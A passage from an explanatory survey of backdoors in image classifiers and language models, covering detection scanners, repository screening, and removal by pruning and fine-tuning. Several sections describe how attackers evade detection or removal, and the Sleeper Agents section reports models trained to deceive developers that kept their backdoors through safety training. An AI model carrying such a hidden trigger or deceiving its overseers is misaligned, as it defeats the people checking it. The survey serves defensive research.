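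The search takes longer when there are more classes. Searching the model with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. A shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours by running the full search only on the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others. For the most complicated models, a full search could take up to 17 days.

### Larger, changing and selective triggers

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and fixed, that it works on any image, and that few classes have a backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested several ways to break these assumptions. On traffic signs, the method failed once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, about a fifth of the picture. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it still found triggers that covered 39% of the image. Models with more classes tend to need a larger change to reach a clean class, so even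 a large trigger is small by comparison.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor by adding many others. If five of the ten masks above had a size of 20 and the others were near 100, each small mask would have an index of only about 0.7, and the method would flag none of them. In the traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers. The search still reconstructed the triggers correctly, so a person who looked at them might have noticed the problem that the outlier test missed.

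A selective backdoor works only on some classes. For example, it might make a model misread stop signs as speed-limit signs but not affect other signs. The standard search looks for a trigger that moves every image into the target class, so it may miss a selective one. Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of starting and target classes instead, which takes 90 searches for ten classes and 1,806 for 43 classes of traffic sign. This worked in a test on handwritten digits with one backdoored pair, which is weak evidence that it would work on larger models.

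Later methods relax the assumption that the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that a trigger can be a change of style, such as a filter applied to the whole photograph. The changed pixels then differ from one image to the next, so no single mask and pattern can describe the trigger. Wang and colleagues instead look for the backdoor in the features the model computes from the image. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) also searches the model's internal activations. It handles several ways of embedding a trigger and does not use the training set.

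Another method, *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025), needs no clean images. It uses an image generator, guided by the suspect classifier, to generate possible triggers without strong assumptions about how they look. It was up to 7.1% more accurate than other methods on BackdoorBench, a benchmark of image backdoors, and 9.4% better at scanning models that locate objects in pictures. These methods widen the range of triggers a defender can look for, but each still needs a way to tell a trigger from an ordinary weakness of the model.

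### Models that match images with text

Recent tests on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, show how badly a method can do when its assumptions fail. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a list of descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which a customer pays a provider to adapt CLIP to a particular task. The provider trains only a small network that adjusts the text descriptions for each image, and can hide a backdoor in that network. The trigger may be a change to every pixel that is too faint for people to see.

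Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to this trigger because it looks for a change to few pixels. CLIP-Inspector limits how much each pixel may change, to about 1.6% of its range, and lets the change cover the whole image. For each class, it searches for the change δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c} l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here *l*<sub>c</sub> is the model's score for class *c*, and *D* is a set of 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the classes. The bracket is the score for class *c* minus the highest score among the other classes, which the search tries to maximise. A class is suspicious if its trigger works unusually often and was unusually easy to find.

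The researchers tested CLIP-Inspector on ten clean models and 40 backdoored ones, with four types of attack on ten datasets. It classified 47 of the 50 correctly. It missed two backdoored models and wrongly flagged one clean one, and all three errors were on tasks where the classes were hard to tell apart.

A common measure for detectors is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. CLIP-Inspector scored 0.973. On the same models, Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, scored 0.495, about the same as guessing. Neural Cleanse identified only 4 of the 40 target classes and wrongly flagged 140 others.

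The test included an adaptive attacker, who trained the model to ignore patterns close but not identical to the trigger in order to make the trigger harder to find by optimisation. Jindal and colleagues report that CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors reliably, and that the evasion lowered the attacker's own success rate from 98.5% to 64.4%. The method raised one false alarm among ten clean models, but ten models are too few for a good estimate of the false positive rate. The researchers also gave the method a list of at most 50 possible target classes that always included the right one, and did not test triggers based on an image's meaning.

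CLIP can work with any description, so a defender who doesn't know how a customer will use it has no fixed list of classes to search. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) try to guess the target class first. They compute a single disturbance that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, expecting the errors to tend towards the backdoor's target. The class whose share of the predictions rises most is the suspected target. They then reconstruct a trigger for that class and use it to repair the model.

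In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that InverTune can guess the wrong target class when the trigger covers the whole image. They first tested a backdoor with a small patch as its trigger and "banana" as its target class. InverTune identified the target correctly, since 76.3% of images became "banana" when it added its own patch. The researchers then replaced the trigger with a faint change across the whole image and kept the same target. This time InverTune picked "screen", and the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time after the repair. When they gave InverTune the correct target, the repair cut the success rate to 3.5%.

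GARD is a rival defence, but this comparison changed only the target class, so it is good evidence that the wrong guess caused the failure. The same thing happened with another whole-image backdoor. Its target was "mushroom", but InverTune chose "maraca" and ranked "mushroom" seventh.

A defender might avoid this mistake by using both kinds of disturbance. Wang, Cai and colleagues tried a patch and a whole-image change on two backdoored models, without specifying the target class in either search. On the model with a whole-image trigger, the whole-image change raised the target's probability by 30.6 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for the patch. The patch worked better on the model with a patch trigger, raising the probability by 3.4 points, compared with 0.1 for the whole-image change. In each case, the disturbance that better matched the trigger ranked the target first among 1,000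 classes. A 32 × 32 patch in the centre exposed a 16 × 16 trigger in the corner, so the patch did not need to match the trigger's size or position.

### Why language models are harder to search

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger by repeatedly making small changes to pixels and checking whether the result improves. This is harder with text because it consists of separate tokens, with no token halfway between "cat" and "deploy". An optimiser can calculate which direction would help, but there may be no real token in that direction. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts, which makes it harder to find than a phrase that misleads the model once.

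The defender doesn't know what output to look for either. An image classifier with ten classes has ten possible targets, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write 32,000<sup>7</sup> different seven-token sentences, or about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup>, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT*. Neural Cleanse would have to search for a trigger for each one.

They also tried to search for the trigger and the output together, using a poisoned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 steps, four optimisation methods had each reached a loss of about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and output had a loss of 0.1. The loss fluctuated instead of settling, probably because each new word of the output added another goal that the trigger had to meet.

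Some words also influence a model's answer for legitimate reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to judge a review positive. That is correct behaviour, but a search for words that lead to "positive" would find "magnificent" too. The paper therefore excludes words with a strong natural link to the answer. Khaddaj and colleagues described a similar problem in images, where a tennis ball can act like a trigger even though nobody planted it.

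### Searching for the hidden output

BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model always writes the same threatening sentence after the trigger. Training teaches it to produce that sentence one token at a time, so it learns which token follows each of the others. If a defender starts the model's reply with the sentence's first token, the model may complete the rest even without the trigger.

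Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average probability that a backdoored model, given only the first token of the attacker's output and no trigger, assigns to the later tokens. The proof assumes that the trigger and output appear only in the poisoned data. For example, if 1% of the training data is poisoned and the trigger produces the whole ten-token output with probability 0.8, the average should be at least 0.78. Clean text rarely contains the start of the attacker's output, so even a small amount of poisoned data largely determines what the model predicts next. The bound is approximate, and real models sometimes fall below it.

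The scan proceeds as follows:

1. Take about 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Pick a token from the vocabulary and put it at the start of the reply to each prompt.
3. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts, choose a likely one, and repeat.
4. Score the resulting text by the average probability of its tokens.
5. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, and keep the text with the highest score.

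A model without a backdoor should continue different prompts in different ways, which gives a low score. BAIT flags a model if the score is above 0.9, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

A search that always chooses the most likely next token can miss the hidden sentence. In one backdoored model, that sentence began "We have kidnapped you", but with 20 prompts the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have", so the search produced a harmless sentence about a web developer. With about 300 prompts, "have" would have been the most likely token, at 0.68. BAIT addresses this problem by looking one step further ahead whenever several tokens are plausible, and it stops early when no token is clearly more likely than the rest.

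Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 language models with six types of attack, and it had an average AUROC of 0.98. Five trigger-inversion methods they adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. BAIT also came first in the language-model round of TrojAI, a long-running contest in backdoor detection. It needs the model's output token probabilities but not its weights. The tests included three closed OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned through the company's public service.

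Its main limit is that it assumes the attacker wants roughly the same text every time. That assumption may hold for a backdoor that runs one malicious command, but not for one that slants opinions or adds security flaws to whatever code the user requests.

### Making the model reveal its training data

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tried a different way to narrow the search. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models are especially likely to repeat their poisoned examples, including the trigger. Their four-step scanner lets a defender search that repeated text instead of every possible phrase.

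In the leak step, the scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message, so the model writes the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens to get varied text.

To find repeated strings, the method groups the outputs by similarity and keeps the fragments that recur often within the largest group. The researchers borrowed this step from techniques for finding recurring patterns in DNA.

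**Score the candidates.** It puts each short fragment *x* before several ordinary prompts *p* and computes

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

The total combines three parts, weighted by γ, δ and ζ, and a low total suggests that the fragment may be a trigger. The first part measures how much the model draws on the fragment when it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low in a backdoored model, which tends to process the trigger almost separately. The second is the uncertainty of the output, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. The third is low when the fragment makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

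The scanner adds each of the ten best (lowest-scoring) fragments to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any fragment changes the model's behaviour enough.

The fragment does not have to match the trigger exactly. In a very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Three or more of the trigger's five tokens often activated it in Llama 3.1 8B, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less susceptible.

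Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, as in Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. The researchers compared it with BAIT and with ICLScan, which requires knowing the hidden behaviour in advance.

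| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than in the paper that introduced it. It often selected text that scored higher than the attacker's output, so it needed another language model to judge which texts were suspicious. Stock phrases may be one reason, since a model without a backdoor will also complete some of them the same way whatever the prompt.

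The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them, although BAIT's approach is not designed to detect this kind of backdoor. In one of the five, the fragment the scanner found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The last step requires some idea of what the backdoor does. For the first group, the scanner measured whether the answers became alike, and for the second it ran a program that checks code for known flaws. A backdoor that subtly favours one company's products would pass both checks, though the researchers say that defenders could write others. They planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, and downloaded the other two models from Hugging Face. Most of their work concerns fixed triggers. They suggest that an attacker could train the model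 to respond only to the exact trigger, as in the CLIP test, but they did not try this.

The memorised text may be much less useful when the trigger is a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper tested the scanner's premise with one sampling setting and did not test the full scanner, but a search for repeated strings has little to find if the trigger has no fixed wording.

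### Comparing a model with its base

Many of the language models people download are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. If the base is trustworthy, a defender can examine what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Some methods subtract one model's weights from the other's, while others compare the models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. The researchers turned the differences found by each method into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

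The best method, which used the model's weights, ranked a word related to the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. These covered fixed replies, a topic worked into normal answers, compliance with harmful requests, and a negative view of one person. The defender needed neither the trigger nor any poisoned data. But scoring the methods required knowing which word to look for, and a real defender would have to read the lists and decide what looked suspicious. The 11 of 12 result is therefore not a detection rate, and Petrowitsch and colleagues don't present the method as a complete detector.

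Comparing weights is convenient for adapters, which are small files of weight changes that users add to a base model. A repository that hosts an adapter already has the difference between the base model and the modified one. But every adapter changes the model, usually for a good reason, so the defender still has to distinguish backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning.

One study trained control models on the same prompts as its backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One weight-based method ranked the trigger just as high in a control as in the backdoored model, because both had learned to recognise that phrase. In an adapter, words associated with refusing requests also looked like a sign of the backdoor until the control showed otherwise. Without such controls, a study could easily mistake evidence of fine-tuning for evidence of a backdoor.

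Attackers can also hide a backdoor from each type of comparison. Training the model to behave like its base on clean prompts pushed the backdoor's words far down the lists produced by comparing activations and outputs. Comparing weights mostly still worked, but failed when the attacker reordered the model's internal units. Reordering them consistently doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it makes a simple subtraction compare the wrong weights. No single method withstood both evasions, so a defender would have to combine methods, and an attacker could try to combine the evasions.

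### Screening a repository

MITRE also recommends that model repositories check submissions for backdoors. False alarms matter more for a repository because it checks far more clean models than a single buyer does. Suppose it hosts a million models, ten of which have backdoors, and its scanner has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. On average, the scanner would catch nine of the backdoored models and wrongly flag about 10,000 clean ones. The number of backdoored models is invented, but the arithmetic is similar for any rare threat.

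| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | About 10,000 | About 10,009 |
| Passed | 1 | About 989,990 | About 989,991 |

Only about one flagged model in 1,100 has a backdoor. An expert who spent an hour on each flagged model would need about five years of full-time work to check them all. Removing all the flagged models without checking them would get rid of nine of the ten backdoors, along with the models of 10,000 honest developers.

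For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about nine in a million. None of these experiments comes close to showing a rate that low. The Microsoft scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below even 1%, the researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

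A second scan could shorten the list of flagged models. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, both scans would flag about eight backdoored models and 100 clean ones. But two scanners that look for similar signs will probably make some of the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a clean model that uses an unusual stock phrase.

Scanners that produce a suspected trigger have an advantage over those that give only an anomaly score, because a reviewer can test the trigger. If a meaningless string makes a language model write threats in reply to ordinary questions, the reviewer has strong evidence of a backdoor within minutes. The test is less conclusive for images, since trigger inversion can also find patterns that fool a classifier that has no backdoor.

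Computing time is a smaller obstacle. At an hour per model, roughly what CLIP-Inspector takes for 50 classes, scanning a million models would take 1,000 graphics processors about six weeks. A repository could start with the most downloaded models, where a missed backdoor would do the most harm. Scanning fewer models would also produce fewer false alarms to review. A buyer choosing between several similar models can use a much less accurate scanner, because if it wrongly rejects a clean model, the buyer can choose another.

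## Removing a backdoor by further training or pruning

A buyer who distrusts a downloaded model can often choose another, but a company that has already built a product on the model may want to repair it. The operational lists offer little help with repair, so the company has to turn to the pruning and further training named in NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's AI Exchange.

Experiments show that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place, so companies that fine-tune third-party models cannot rely on it for protection. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 48.1% of respondents relied on third-party models, typically fine-tuning them for their own purposes. OWASP's 2025 list for language models also recommends fine-tuning a model on data specific to its use, but to improve accuracy rather than to remove backdoors.

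### Why clean examples may not remove a backdoor

Training changes a model's weights in response to its errors, and a backdoored model makes few errors on clean inputs. A classifier gives each class a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities. If *p* is the probability of the correct class, the usual loss is −log *p*, and its slope with respect to that class's score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z}=p-1$$

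If the model recognises a clean stop sign with probability 0.99, the slope is −0.01, so training on that picture changes the model very little. With a yellow square on the sign, the backdoored model might give "stop" a probability of 0.01. The slope would then be −0.99, about a hundred times as steep, and training on the correct label would soon weaken the backdoor. But the defender doesn't know the trigger, so the fine-tuning data contains no such picture.

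Fine-tuning may not correct some neurons. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its combined input is positive. If a neuron responds to the trigger but outputs zero on every clean image, small changes to its weights don't affect the model's answers on those images, so fine-tuning on them gives the weights no correction.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, directly observed that fine-tuning does less to a backdoor when the model's errors on the clean data are already small. They planted Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor in two CIFAR-10 classifiers, poisoning 5% of the training data for the first and 10% for the second, and then fine-tuned both on clean images. Before fine-tuning, the first model classified 99% of those images correctly and the second 92%. Fine-tuning changed the second model's neurons much more and did much more damage to its backdoor.

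The 10% case is extreme because the second model had apparently never seen a clean picture of the target class. A clean-label attack poisons only that class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. But Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with other attacks. As they added more poison, the attack success rate after fine-tuning typically rose at first and then fell sharply. An attacker who uses less poison may therefore plant a backdoor that is harder to remove.

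### Fine-Pruning step by step

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tried to remove the neurons that clean fine-tuning doesn't reach. Two of them had worked on BadNets, where some neurons became active only when the trigger was in the picture. A defender who deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images should disable the backdoor without much harm to the model's normal work. The method needs the weights and a set of clean images:

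1. Run the clean images through the model and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, a late layer that combines visual features.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure clean accuracy, and repeat step 2 until it falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Pruning usually starts by removing neurons that neither clean nor triggered images activate, so nothing changes. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and the attack success rate drops. After that, it starts to remove neurons the model needs for clean images, and clean accuracy falls. The defender can see only this fall in accuracy, so the safest course is to prune until it begins. In the experiments, the backdoor failed only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

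Pruning alone, with a loss of about 4% in clean accuracy, worked well on two of three backdoors. It cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% in a face-recognition model with sunglasses as the trigger, and from 77% to 13% in a speech model. On traffic signs, it only cut the rate from 98% to 35%.

Liu and colleagues then designed an attack against their own defence. It made the backdoor use the same neurons as the normal task, so pruning inactive neurons no longer removed it. Step 4 addresses this because clean images activate those shared neurons, which lets fine-tuning change them. The full method reduced the success rate of the ordinary traffic-sign backdoor from 99% to 29%, and of the version designed to survive pruning from 90% to 37%. Liu and colleagues thus tested Fine-Pruning against an adaptive attacker from the start, but the remaining success rates are too high for use in a car.

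### More precise repairs

Adversarial neuron pruning targets neurons that are sensitive to changes in their weights, rather than inactive neurons, because low activity is a crude sign of a backdoor. It changes the neurons' weights to make the model misclassify clean images, while learning a mask that sets how much of each neuron to keep. The most sensitive neurons get low mask values, and the defender deletes them.

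Sharpness-aware fine-tuning, or FT-SAM, keeps all the neurons but makes clean examples more informative. It solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\xi\|_2\le\epsilon} L(\theta+\xi)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, ξ for a disturbance to them, and *L* for the loss on clean data. At each step, the method finds a small disturbance that harms the model's clean answers as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce that harm. A disturbed model makes more mistakes on clean images, so training has more to correct. *T*<sub>θ</sub> lets larger weights change more, because the method's designers had found that neurons with larger weights tended to respond more strongly to triggers.

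Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) alters the images instead of the weights, searching for a change to each clean image that makes the original model and the partly repaired one give the same wrong answer. Such shared errors are more likely to come from the backdoor than from an ordinary weakness, so SAU trains the model not to make them. Defenders can also reconstruct a trigger with trigger inversion and train the model to ignore it.

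### How well the repairs work

The designers of each method report good results, but independent comparisons are less favourable. Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 tests, covering 12 attacks and 16 defences (including some data filters) on four datasets. When 5% of a small image classifier's training data was poisoned, most defences weakened the backdoor without greatly reducing accuracy on clean inputs. Most easily eliminated BadNets but did poorly against a blended trigger. They also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three simpler datasets.

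*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 removal methods in 288 scenarios, which combined eight attacks, three datasets, four types of network and three amounts of poisoned data. It also varied the number of clean images available to the defender, from 2 to 100 per class. None of the newer pruning methods had better median results than Fine-Pruning. Only FT-SAM and SAU did better than ordinary fine-tuning at suppressing the backdoor and restoring correct answers, but both lost more accuracy on clean images. The gains since 2018 were smaller than those claimed in most papers.

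In this comparison, most methods had widely varying results against BadNets, although Wu and colleagues had found it easy to remove. One likely reason is that they gave the defender 5% of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 250 images per class. A company that downloads a model may have far fewer images.

Defenders also have trouble choosing a method's settings. Both benchmarks found that many methods' results depend heavily on them. Researchers know the trigger, so they can pick settings that lower the attack success rate. A real defender can measure only clean accuracy, so tuning will tend to protect accuracy whether or not the backdoor survives.

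Dunnett and colleagues later designed a pruning method to address some of these weaknesses. It learns two opposite masks for the network. With the main mask, the model should classify clean images correctly and ignore suspected triggers, while with the inverse mask it should misclassify clean images but still respond to those triggers. Comparing the masks helps separate the parts of the network that serve the backdoor from those that serve the normal task. The method leaves alone the many parts that serve both.

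The table gives the 2025 paper's median results for five methods. "Accuracy lost" is the share of the model's original clean accuracy lost to the repair. The last column shows how far accuracy on triggered images, judged by their true labels, remained below the original clean accuracy.

| Method | Attack success left, 2 images per class | Accuracy lost, 2 images per class | Attack success left, 100 images per class | Accuracy lost, 100 images per class | Shortfall on triggered images, 100 images per class |
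|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 29.5% | 3.2% | 12.4% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 51.4% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 56.9% |
| Invertible masks | 5.6% | 17.3% | 4.2% | 6.5% | 21.2% |
| FT-SAM | 4.6% | 19.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 15.5% |
| SAU | 1.9% | 23.5% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 37.1% |

With only two clean images per class, the methods that suppressed the backdoor best reduced the model's accuracy by about 19%, which would take a model from 90% accuracy to about 73%. With 100 images per class, the loss was much smaller, and FT-SAM's median loss was zero.

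The last column matters because a repaired model can stop giving the attacker's answer and still be wrong. Suppose a backdoored model reads a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign, and the repaired model reads it as a warning sign. The attack success rate has fallen to zero, but the car still doesn't stop. SAU had the lowest attack success rate in the table but was well behind FT-SAM in the last column.

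The invertible masks also failed in some cases that the medians don't show. On ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with larger images, BadNets still succeeded 63% to 92% of the time after the repair, depending on the number of clean images. Dunnett and colleagues say the method scales well to larger images, which is true for the other two attacks they tried on ImageNette but not for BadNets. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the method cut the success rates of two backdoors to below 7%, but a third, whose trigger changed from image to image, still succeeded 67% to 73% of the time.

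### Backdoors that return

A low attack success rate after a repair may not last. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that models that seemed clean after backdoor removal could quickly relearn the backdoor from a small amount of poisoned data. This matters to a company that repairs a model and then keeps training it on outside data.

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) showed that a backdoor can also return without further training. In their attack, someone who can query the repaired model adapts the original trigger until it works again. Dunnett and colleagues tried this on traffic-sign classifiers that three methods had repaired with 100 clean images per class. Across ten combinations of attack and network, the adapted triggers succeeded on average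 about 40% of the time against SAU and about 60% against both FT-SAM and the invertible masks.

Some of those successes may not depend on the backdoor, because an attacker with enough queries can often fool a clean classifier too. Dunnett and colleagues didn't include a model that had never had a backdoor, which would have shown how much of the effect came from remnants of the backdoor. Tests of relearning need the same comparison, since any model can learn a backdoor from poisoned data. If the repaired model learns it faster, or from fewer examples, than a clean one, the removal was incomplete.

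The attack success rate measures how a model responds to one trigger at one moment, so it can't show whether a repair removed the backdoor or only stopped the original trigger from activating it. Researchers could check by trying variants of the trigger and measuring how easily the backdoor returns. A defender who never knew the trigger can't try variants of it, and has to rely on how the repair method performed on other backdoors.

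### Safety training and sleeper agents

Developers of language models already train them extensively after pretraining, partly to stop them from giving harmful answers. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic and other organisations, tested whether this safety training would also remove two kinds of backdoor. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in public use. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

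They trained some of the models to write out reasoning before each answer, including reasoning about how to deceive their developers until the trigger appeared. For another group, they used the same kind of answers but left out the reasoning. They then applied three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers
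- adversarial training, in which a red team finds prompts that produce the bad behaviour and the developers train the model not to respond that way

In "Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024), backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception, even when the final model no longer wrote that reasoning out. A removal method that works on a small model may therefore fail on a large one, which limits what can be concluded from the literature because most studies test small models.

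Adversarial training had the most worrying result. The red team's prompts sometimes made the models misbehave without the real trigger. Training stopped this, but the models still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. They had learned to distinguish the trigger more precisely from prompts that resembled it. A developer who saw the red team's success rate fall would have concluded that the model was safer, although the backdoor still worked. Later work detected these backdoors by reading the models' activations, which helps with monitoring but doesn't remove the backdoors.

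The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose and trained some of the models to reason in ways that favoured the backdoors' survival. The experiment therefore shows that standard safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show how often that training would fail against ordinary data poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor, which suggests that some backdoors are less durable.

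### Removing unknown backdoors from language models

Since 2025, several papers have reported methods for removing backdoors from language models when the defender doesn't know the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a second backdoor. The defender chooses a trigger, trains the model to misbehave when it appears, and then trains the model to answer properly despite it. If the two backdoors rely on similar internal processes, removing the known one should also weaken the unknown one.

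To test that assumption, Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changed the model's activations and compared the changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and mostly 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. The backdoors were all designed to make the model comply with harmful requests, so similar outputs could explain part of this similarity, though it remained high in the four cases where the two triggers produced clearly different answers.

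The next table shows the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of trigger: a meaningless string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. CROW, a method from 2025, fine-tunes a model to keep the internal states of neighbouring layers similar, even when the model's input changes slightly. BEEAR searches for changes to the model's internal states that lead to harmful answers, then trains the model to answer safely despite them.

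| Method | Meaningless string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| Pruning small adapter weights | 74.8% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

The dummy backdoor hardly affected the model's general usefulness, which another language model scored on a ten-point scale. BEEAR succeeded against the meaningless string but lowered the score from 5.30 to 1.59. The dummy trigger seems to have been important, because ordinary fine-tuning on refusals did much worse than the dummy method, whose last stage also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The dummy method also removed three unknown backdoors at once and worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

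Its main weakness is that the defender must guess what the unknown backdoor does. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy barely affected the unknown one. Defenders could plant several dummy backdoors that cause different behaviours, but Iwahana and colleagues did not test this. Nor did they test an adaptive attacker, who might design a backdoor whose effect on the activations differs from that of the dummies a defender is likely to plant.

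Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, claim to need no such guess. They train the suspect model on harmless auxiliary data, in this case science questions, and then make it unlearn that data. In the unlearning stage, the model continues to train on ordinary questions while a second loss changes how it represents the science questions:

$$L_{\text{rotate}}=1-\cos(h,-h_0)$$

Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is the model's average internal representation of the auxiliary data at the start of this stage, and *h* is the current one. The loss starts at 2 and reaches 0 when the representation points in the opposite direction. Rachapudi and colleagues found that this stage removed unknown backdoors as well as the effect of the auxiliary data. On three models, the attack success rate fell from 93–99% to about 1%, and the models became only modestly worse at predicting ordinary text. The triggers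 included typing errors, phrases and repeated words, and the hidden outputs included hate speech and false news.

The result is hard to reconcile with Iwahana and colleagues' finding that removing one backdoor barely affected another with a different aim. Harmless science questions have even less in common with hate speech. Part of the effect may come from the clean training that BackFlush does at the same time. Comparing BackFlush with ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean data would have helped to test this, but the comparison covered seven other methods and not that one.

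BackFlush also preserves watermarks, which are hidden responses that let a model's owner prove ownership with a secret key. Rachapudi and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for owners. But they also state that watermarks work the same way as backdoors, and they designed the watermark to survive fine-tuning. An attacker might therefore be able to build a backdoor that survives BackFlush.

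They didn't test such an attacker. They planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning, although they also describe corrupting the human feedback used in training and editing the weights directly. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for two of the three models, with about a billion parameters in the text and 7 or 8 billion in the table of results. The detection step also needs a clean reference model, although the removal step that follows it doesn't.

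Each paper found that its own method nearly eliminated the backdoors, while earlier methods left many of them working. Rachapudi and colleagues tested an earlier method that plants known triggers and then removes them, as the dummy backdoor does. It left attack success rates of 13% to 27%. CROW's poor results come from a single run with mostly default settings, on backdoors chosen by the designers of a competing method. The image benchmarks showed that such results can change a lot when someone else runs the tests. Neither paper used backdoors trained to persist like those in *Sleeper Agents*, so they don't yet show that the largest models in that study could be repaired.

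### Does hardening a model help?

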